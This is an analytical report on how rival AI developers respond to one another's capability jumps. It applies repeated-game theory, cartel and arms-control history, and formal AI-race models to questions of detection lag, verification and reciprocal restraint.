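# How rival AI developers can respond to one another's capability jumps

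## Capability jumps and how rivals answer them today

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and each considers the others when planning its work. A capability jump is an advance by one of them large enough to change what a rival would sensibly do, whether or not the company has released the model. The rival can hold back, ask for proof that the new system is safe, threaten the developer or the state behind it, or speed up. Matching, which means speeding up or releasing a comparable model, has been the usual response since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

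Matching a rival's capability jump leaves less time to test a model and fix its faults, and some of the people who run AI companies say so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that commercial competition can make the risks of AI more acute. He called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the rate of capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Other proposals range from hotlines between governments to threats of sabotage. States faced a similar problem with battleships and nuclear warheads, and their agreements offer a partial test of what might work for AI.

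### What counts as a jump

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A rival that knows this trend expects roughly two more points every seven weeks, and a release that delivers them on time gives it little reason to change its plans. A release is a jump for a rival if it departs from what that rival expected, so the same release can be a jump for some rivals and not for others. It might beat the trend, for instance, or come from a company that nobody had counted as a serious competitor.

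Rivals usually learn of a capability jump when a company releases a model, which can be months after the jump happened inside the company. Anthropic's Mythos model is the best recent example. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites an October 2026 message in which Amodei said the delay lasted four months, from February to June, and that his company had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months because of it. That lead never appeared on the public index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that Anthropic released on 9 June, scored 161.0. Anyone who watched only released models would have put OpenAI in front that spring, when, by Amodei's account, Anthropic was ahead. His account deserves some caution because it concerns his own company.

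A company can also use a model it hasn't released. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a partial form had begun across the industry and that it had made progress "drastically faster" since about that summer. If he is right, a company can use a capability jump that no outsider has seen to help produce the next one.

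### Who the rivals are and how far apart they stand

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the second quarter of that year, counted five companies able to pay for such training and judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic were leading. More companies have since looked competitive. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, placed Meta third among developers, although Second Thoughts had seen no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge general model from Meta. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site.

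The Chinese developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them publish their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They are also much poorer than their American rivals. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of the six leading Chinese AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's, and American computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

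The US and Chinese governments may want different things from AI. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a US House committee that Beijing aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors as a general-purpose technology, rather than to reach human-level general intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further and argues that American companies promoted the story of a race with China because it served their interests. But Chan's description covers official policy, and Chinese companies could still race for commercial reasons.

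Leads among the American companies are short. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between that release and June 2026, seventeen models held the top place for a median of about seven weeks each, some by statistically insignificant margins. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes GPT-4's long lead to the time rivals needed to match it, and treats the later turnover as a sign of fiercer competition. The dates only partly support this explanation, because some of the turnover came from OpenAI replacing its own models. Three of the six longest leads Epoch lists (those of OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5) ended on the day the company released a better model.

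On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he estimated that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Independent estimates of China's lag mostly fall near the lower end of that range. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models of any origin, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, which are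 among the skills that worry governments most.

The true gap may be wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Epoch dates models by public release, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months and Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds about two months to the American lead to account for this. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though its data are not conclusive.

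Headlines about parity are based on a different measure, the gap in model scores. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. A small gap in scores can still take months to close, and that time matters more than the score gap to a rival deciding how to react.

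ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, and they buy datasets and reuse techniques that American companies have already paid to prove. If the estimate is roughly right, a slower leader would also slow its followers, since they would have less to copy.

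### Four cases of matching

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but kept out of general use. That December, Google learned how much the public wanted such a product and that it might threaten web search. The New York Times reported on 21 December that Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and had moved teams to AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Google already had the technology, but OpenAI's release very probably determined when Google made it public.

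The second case is weaker evidence that one developer's jump prompted a rival's release. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with performance near that of the best American models and a claimed training cost of about $6 million. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had previewed the model on 20 December, a month before R1, and had said then that it would come out around the end of January. After R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward, so the jump may have affected later releases.

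Another response to R1 was to try to slow the rival down. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made American limits on chip sales to China more important. He was less surprised by R1 than investors were. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had followed DeepSeek for more than a year, and that the new development was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier.

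In the third case, a jump visibly changed how a rival used its staff. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 153.4 on Epoch's index, about three points above OpenAI's best model, which was six weeks old. At the trend rate, scores would have risen by just over one and a half points in that time. According to The Wall Street Journal and The Information, Altman told employees in a memo at the start of December that OpenAI was in its own "code red" and would postpone advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It scored 153.8, and its lead over Gemini was well within the margin of error.

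Twenty-three days is too short to train and test a frontier model from scratch. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters at the launch that the code red had helped but was not the reason for its timing. Most likely, OpenAI already had GPT-5.2 well advanced, and Gemini 3 led OpenAI to shift people and attention towards finishing it.

The most recent case shows why close release dates are weak evidence that one company was responding to another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first that week and Astra second, four points above Astra's predecessor. Reuters had reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in the coming Astra model. OpenAI had therefore built Astra before Fable 5.1 came out, and Anthropic had known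 for more than three weeks that Astra was coming. Either company might have chosen its release date with the other in mind, but the public record does not show whether either did.

Rival developers often release models almost simultaneously. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, with scores of 155.6 and 155.9. Freedom Bunker reports that on 22 September OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. To respond that quickly, a company must already have a nearly finished model, which it began training months earlier in the expectation that its rival was doing the same. An agreement that takes effect only when a jump becomes public would therefore come too late to change most of the response.

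Companies can match one another's precautions too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Almost every time, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that while a leading company has the most influence over others' safety practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The evidence is one executive's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible for precautions that do little to slow a company down.

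### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives two simple reasons why companies that would prefer a slower race may still run a fast one. In both games below, frontier developers A and B each choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain themselves or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result for each company is to race while the other holds back.

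| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Better information about the rival does not help, because racing is better for each developer whatever the other does. A promise helps only if breaking it carries a penalty. Real companies face each other again with every new model, and repeated play can change this outcome.

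The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Its payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the 5 and the 3 are swapped.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching whatever B does, so joint restraint and a race are both stable once both sides expect them. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to show restraint. If A puts that probability at p, restraint earns A an average of 5p, and racing earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is the better choice when p is above one third. If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 4.5, p must exceed two thirds. A larger reward for racing alone therefore raises the confidence each company needs in the other before restraint is its better choice, even when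 both prefer joint restraint.

Which game describes AI competition depends mostly on what a company or state expects to happen if it wins alone. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a prize large enough for a prisoner's dilemma. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman implied a smaller prize in an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI (one whose aims fit those of its makers) might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A developer that believes this has less to gain from building such an AI first.

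Public statements seldom settle which of the two games developers are playing. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position, which he summarised as wanting everyone to slow down but refusing to stop alone. He argued that if Anthropic thinks things would go well with about 80% probability in its own hands and 60% in a rival's, stopping alone is a bad bet. The argument is sound, but it fits both tables, since in each of them joint restraint beats a joint race and restraint alone is the worst outcome. The games differ in what Anthropic would do if it knew that everyone else had stopped, and no company has yet had to make that choice.

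The fear of being the only one to show restraint is even stronger between states. Even Anthropic, which favours pacing, holds that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their advantage over China.

### Five parts of an alternative

Any arrangement meant to improve on matching has to detect a jump, notify the other parties, respond in an agreed way, verify that everyone has complied, and penalise those who have not.

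Developers must detect a rival's advance before they can respond to it. The detection lag is the time between a rival's capability jump, or its breach of an agreement, and when others learn of it. Anthropic had Mythos in February 2026 and explained publicly in April why it was withholding the model, so a rival that relied on Anthropic's statements would have had a detection lag of about two months.

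Notification can shorten the lag if the developer has a duty or a reason to tell others. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. But a capability jump need not involve an incident, so such a hotline could go unused during the events that matter most to a rival.

The response is the rule for what developers do after a capability jump. Under reciprocal restraint, each developer holds back only as long as its rivals do. A company can write such a rule into a conditional commitment, a published promise whose terms depend on what rivals do. Another possible rule is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build a more capable one.

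Verification means checking with evidence that a party has done what it promised. Anthropic's six-week delay shows why it is needed. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators as a partial remedy. These are independent assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company, and he calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

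A penalty changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing against a restrained rival earns 5 and restraint earns 3, so a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone makes restraint the better reply and turns the game into a stag hunt. That assumes every breach is detected; if the others catch only half, the penalty has to exceed 4. Some penalties already exist by accident. For example, Anthropic also disclosed its delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement carries legal risk.

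## When reciprocal restraint can hold

Rivals who will meet again can punish a breach themselves by racing in later rounds. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when that threat is enough to deter a breach. In it, two developers play the game described above every month, remember earlier rounds and care about future ones. The simplest and harshest version of reciprocal restraint is grim trigger, in which a developer holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for good.

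### The condition for restraint

In game theorists' notation, T is a developer's monthly payoff when it races and its rival holds back, R when both hold back, P when both race, and S when it alone holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much next month's payoff counts compared with this month's, so a payoff two months away counts for δ². The detection lag is k months.

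A developer that always holds back collects R every month, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats collects T for k months, until its rival finds out, and P in every month after that. Its total is [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. For a lag of one month, this is the standard threshold in the theory of repeated games, which *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives in different notation.

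| Detection lag | Lowest δ at which restraint pays | Highest monthly chance that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 months | 0.79 | 21% |
| 6 months | 0.89 | 11% |

In the last column, δ is the chance that the race is still open next month. δ^k is then the chance that it is still open when the rival discovers the breach, and restraint is worthwhile only if that chance is at least one half. With a six-month lag, restraint stops being worthwhile once the monthly chance of a decisive win exceeds about 11%. With a lag of about two months, as in the Mythos case, the limit would have been 29%.

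The result depends on several assumptions. Both developers have the same payoffs, which don't change from month to month. Each developer always detects the other's breach after exactly k months, never raises a false alarm, and retaliates immediately and permanently. The race ends at random, at a rate neither developer can influence, and both receive zero payoffs afterwards.

That last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a decisive win benefits the winner, and a developer that races alone is more likely to win. The simplest correction is to include the better odds of winning in T. If this raises T from 5 to 11, the threshold rises to 0.8. With a six-month lag, restraint then fails once the monthly chance of a decisive win exceeds 4%.

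When the condition holds, restraint can last once both sides expect it, but a race between them is just as stable, as in the stag hunt.

### False alarms

Developers will often have to judge their rivals from ambiguous evidence. A rival with an unexpectedly strong model might have broken an agreed limit, or it might have had a good idea and stayed within the limit.

Cartels have the same difficulty. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high but cannot see one another's output. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats or when demand is weak. When the price falls very low, the firms compete hard for a while before they return to restraint. Price wars therefore break out even when nobody has cheated. The firms know this but still have to fight them, because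 a firm that expected the others to excuse every low price would produce more.

Suppose that each month there is a probability f that one developer wrongly concludes the other has cheated and retaliates permanently. Restraint then survives the month only if the race stays open and there is no false alarm, so δ(1 − f) replaces δ in the condition above. If f is 5% and the detection lag is six months, the highest monthly chance of a decisive win at which restraint can hold drops from 11% to about 6%. Restraint would also last only 20 months on average before a false alarm ended it.

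Limiting the length of retaliation would reduce the harm from mistakes, but retaliation still has to last long enough to deter cheating. Suppose the race has a 5% chance of ending each month. If rivals discover cheating after one month, two months of racing in response are enough to remove the gain from cheating. If they take six months to discover it, they must race for at least nine. Slow detection therefore requires longer retaliation, which makes a false alarm more harmful.

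### More than two rivals, and unequal ones

If each of five companies had a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm every month, the monthly chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 10%. With a six-month lag, the monthly chance of a decisive win could then be no more than about 1.4% for restraint to hold.

In a larger group, a company that races to punish another's breach also hurts the companies that kept their word and gives them a reason to race. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of models with many players, emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A penalty that falls only on the company that broke its word, such as losing access to chips, would avoid much of the problem with racing, provided that the others could tell which company was responsible.

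Inequality between developers is a separate obstacle because the condition has to hold for each of them. Joint restraint that preserves current positions is worth more to the leader than to a follower. Suppose it is worth 4 a month to the leader and 2 to the follower, with the other payoffs unchanged. The leader's threshold falls to 0.25 and the follower's rises to 0.75. With a six-month lag, the leader would hold back as long as the monthly chance of a decisive win was below 21%, but the follower would do so only below about 5%. Restraint therefore depends on the follower, so a leader that wants it may have to offer the follower something in return.

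The size of the lead matters most between the United States and China. A Chinese developer seven months behind has less reason to accept a freeze than an American one that expects to regain first place within weeks.

### How people play repeated games

The best-known evidence on strategies comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Contestants submitted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod played them against one another. Fourteen game theorists entered the first tournament, which used games of fixed length. The second drew 62 entries, and each game had about a 0.35% chance of ending after every round.

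Tit-for-tat won both of Robert Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it retaliates after a breach and resumes cooperating once the other player does.

Axelrod used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but his tournaments favored cooperation much more than an AI race would. Players saw every move immediately and correctly, and games in the second tournament had an expected length of 289 rounds. Mistakes are a serious problem for tit-for-tat, because if two players use it and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the cycle. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that the strategies that do well in a tournament may not be the ones people use.

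Their survey is the better source on how people behave. It pools 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In the repeated versions, participants played several games with different partners, and after each round the game continued with a known probability. By their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the opening round when the theoretical condition for lasting cooperation held, compared with 14% when it did not. The condition therefore matters a great deal, but about half of the participants still defected when it held.

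Part of the explanation is that the condition assumes the other side will hold back. A more cautious player would ask whether to hold back if the other side were equally likely to follow grim trigger or to race every time. The answer depends on S, the payoff for holding back while the other side races, which does not appear in the original condition. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ^k must be at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. With a six-month lag, this lowers the highest tolerable chance of a decisive win from 11% a month to 8%.

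Passing this stricter test did not guarantee cooperation either. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when the test was passed, 56% of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game, and 63% in the first round of their fifteenth. They saw high rates of cooperation only when cooperating was the better choice even for someone with little confidence in the other player. An agreement between AI developers that barely meets the mathematical conditions for cooperation would probably fail.

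The participants also needed practice. Using the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increased first-round cooperation by roughly 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 points in the fifteenth. Companies and governments may learn something from each new model, but they will not get to repeat the whole race.

### How forgiving to be

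*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested what people do when they cannot be sure a breach was deliberate. At Harvard, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions a computer reversed one move in eight at random. Participants saw the move their partner ended up making, but not the one their partner had chosen.

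Participants who cooperated paid a cost to give their partner a benefit 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as large. At the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with fewer errors and with none. The table shows how participants played the last four games of these sessions. Leniency is how often they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness is how often they returned to cooperation after punishing a defection.

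| Share of moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A few errors did not measurably reduce cooperation, apparently because participants made allowances for them. Many said afterwards that they had let a first defection pass because they assumed it was a mistake.

Lenient strategies also scored well when cooperation brought large benefits. For the games with the highest benefit and error rate, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies that participants were using. Tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only after two defections in a row, would earn 29.7 points, compared with 29.0 for ordinary tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection.

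The sessions in which the benefit was twice the cost match the AI example more closely, because (T − R)/(T − P) is 0.5 in both. Leniency had only a small advantage in these sessions. The best strategy in use was a patient form of grim trigger, which cooperated until there had been two consecutive rounds with a defection and then defected permanently. It would earn 9.0 points, against 8.7 for either form of tit-for-tat and 8.5 for constant defection. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, constant defection did best.

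These results are clearer support for overlooking a first doubtful signal than for returning to restraint after repeated ones. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a single attempt to repeat the study, from 2016, and records it as successful.

AI developers have three reasons to be less lenient than the participants were. A developer that trusts the wrong rival might lose the race, whereas a participant who trusted the wrong partner lost a few points. Rivals can also exploit leniency. Someone who knows that a partner punishes only two defections in a row can defect every other round. Finally, waiting for more evidence lengthens the detection lag. If signs of cheating arrive three months apart and a developer waits for the second, k rises from three to six and the tolerable chance of a decisive win falls from 21% a month to 11%.

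A developer could ask for an explanation or an inspection after the first bad signal, and race only if the answer was unsatisfactory. None of the strategies in the experiment included that option. Asking would take some time, but less than waiting for another breach.

### Restraint without an agreement

States sometimes try to start reciprocal restraint without negotiating. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke define tacit bargaining as trying to influence another state's choices through actions rather than diplomatic exchanges. Their 1980s article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* gives the example of a country at war that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

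In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily put half of its nuclear forces out of action. It would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, bury half its Minuteman silos under 20 metres of earth and mothball half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the cuts permanent if the Soviets did. If they refused, the United States could reverse the cuts. An AI developer could similarly delay a training run for a few weeks and extend the delay only if its rivals joined in.

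Such a gesture works only if the other side wants restraint and recognises the gesture. In their simulations, Downs and Rocke paired a state with a rival whose strategy it did not know. The rival might match the state's last move, keep building whatever the state did, or practise what they call cautious reciprocity, answering a cut with a smaller one. A half-sized reply is easy to mistake for a refusal, and the simulated states were also biased in how they interpreted each other's moves. Downs and Rocke write that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, while assuming a smaller one would be "historically naive".

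*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) points out that an arms race requires only that each side prefer a joint build-up to disarming alone. The two sides' other preferences may differ, so they may be playing different games. A gesture that would persuade a rival in a stag hunt might give an advantage to a rival that wants to win no matter what. The paper also lists other sources of uncertainty, including poor intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation and problems of control.

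AI developers would face most of these difficulties. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining was the kind of move that could open tacit bargaining, but its critics could not tell whether the company had given anything up. A rival that doubts a gesture involved any sacrifice has little reason to reciprocate. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1990) later applied the idea of tacit bargaining to maintaining treaties, whose parties must also decide how to respond to each other's conduct after signing.

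### One race or many rounds

Everything so far assumes that developers can retaliate in later rounds. If the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system gains a permanent advantage, as Trump's view of the race implies, its rivals cannot punish it afterwards, and the game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The main reply is that leads have been short and none has yet ended the competition. If there had been an 11% chance of a decisive win in each of the 39 months from March 2023 to June 2026, the chance of seeing no such win would have been about 1%. The repeated game is therefore very probably the better description of that period.

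This is weaker evidence about the future, because a decisive win may become more likely as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Rivals used to close a lead of a few months, but recursive self-improvement could make such a lead keep growing. The disagreement over whether AI is a one-shot race is largely about whether and how soon that will happen.

A known end date for the race can undermine restraint well before that date. Suppose all the developers knew that the race would end in a particular month. If cheating took six months to detect, nobody could punish cheating in the final six months, so everyone would expect the others to race then. The threat to end restraint would therefore deter less cheating in the months before, since restraint was about to end anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so restraint could break down right away.

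People do not follow this logic fully, but they do tend to cooperate less when they know when a game will end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length, and participants cooperated significantly more when the end was random. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette write that cooperation typically collapses near the end of fixed-length games. They also report an experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which players were more likely to defect if they knew the round was the last.

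Uncertainty about when the race will end therefore helps sustain restraint, as long as the chance of its ending soon stays low. A developer that becomes confident of a decisive breakthrough by a certain date has much less to fear from retaliation, and rivals that suspect such confidence have good reason to worry. Faster detection can partly offset this danger. If the monthly chance of a decisive win rose to 15% and stayed there, restraint would fail with a six-month detection lag but could still hold with a three-month lag.

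## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

In the repeated game above, faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain. By contrast, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents one of the first formal models of an AI race, found that a disaster becomes more likely as competing teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. Later models reverse this result when luck plays a large part, when coming second is tolerable, or when rivals can see whether the others have slowed down.

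### A race with one winner

In the model, several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

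A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All teams choose their safety levels at the same time, and each makes the best choice given what the others do.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and chance has given team A a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.6. Team A wins in all three information settings that Armstrong and colleagues compared, but its level of safety differs between them.

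If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same level of safety. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(2e), which is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

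If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and B chooses 0.3. A wins 0.4 to 0.3, and the risk is 60%.

If both capabilities are public, A has to take B's actual capability into account. With a safety of 0.3, A would score 0.5, and B could beat it with a safety just below 0.1. B would prefer the resulting small chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it when e = 1. A can prevent this only by reducing its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, so that B would have to give up all precautions just to draw level. With A's safety at 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80%.

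Public information is dangerous here because the teams are close. If B's capability were 0.1, A could set its safety at 0.7 and still win, and the risk would be 30%. The risk in the other two settings would stay the same, because A would not know how far ahead it was.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the following risks of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

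| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the largest increase comes when teams learn their own capability. A team that finds it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race, and stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance by pointing out that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Today's frontier developers test their models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant to them.

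In those two columns, making capabilities public leaves the average risk unchanged or increases it when enmity is at its maximum, but reduces it from 56% to 42% when enmity is 0.5. The risk falls because a lead of 0.5 is then enough for the leader to take every precaution. The columns therefore do not support a general warning against openness. This exception appears in the paper's discussion but not in its abstract.

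### Luck and the losers' precautions

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled a race between two states in which luck also matters. A higher score improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is.

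With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was below. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 77% of the time. When decisiveness is lower, luck may decide the race, so cutting corners gains little, and rivals who know they are close have the most reason to restore their precautions.

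Decisiveness can increase during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and work on it had become secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer early in a race and private knowledge is safer near the end. For AI, this would mean that openness is most dangerous when a developer believes it is close to a decisive system.

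The original model also leaves out the danger from the losers' systems, although in practice several AI developers test and release powerful models, any of which could cause harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, the risk rose in all three information settings. Each state's own precautions then did less to protect it, so it invested less in them.

Their historical examples are less convincing than their model. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up. But the American arsenal grew to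 more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the United States knew it was ahead.

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 fits the model better. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he raised its priority after Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. A close rival's public demonstration led to faster work, much as Google's Gemini 3 did at OpenAI in 2025.

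### When the laggard is the danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a larger lead always makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a larger lead may not make the race safer when a state can wait until it understands a technology better. In their model, two states gain knowledge at random over time, and each can see how much the other has. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster caused by either state harms both.

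In one numerical example, a laggard that deploys the best system it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. Once it catches up with the leader, it can deploy an equally capable system with a 1% chance. If enmity is high and the laggard's system is good enough to win, the laggard won't wait to catch up, so the race is safer when the two are equally advanced. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard could not win even by cutting corners on safety, it holds back, and the danger grows as it catches up.

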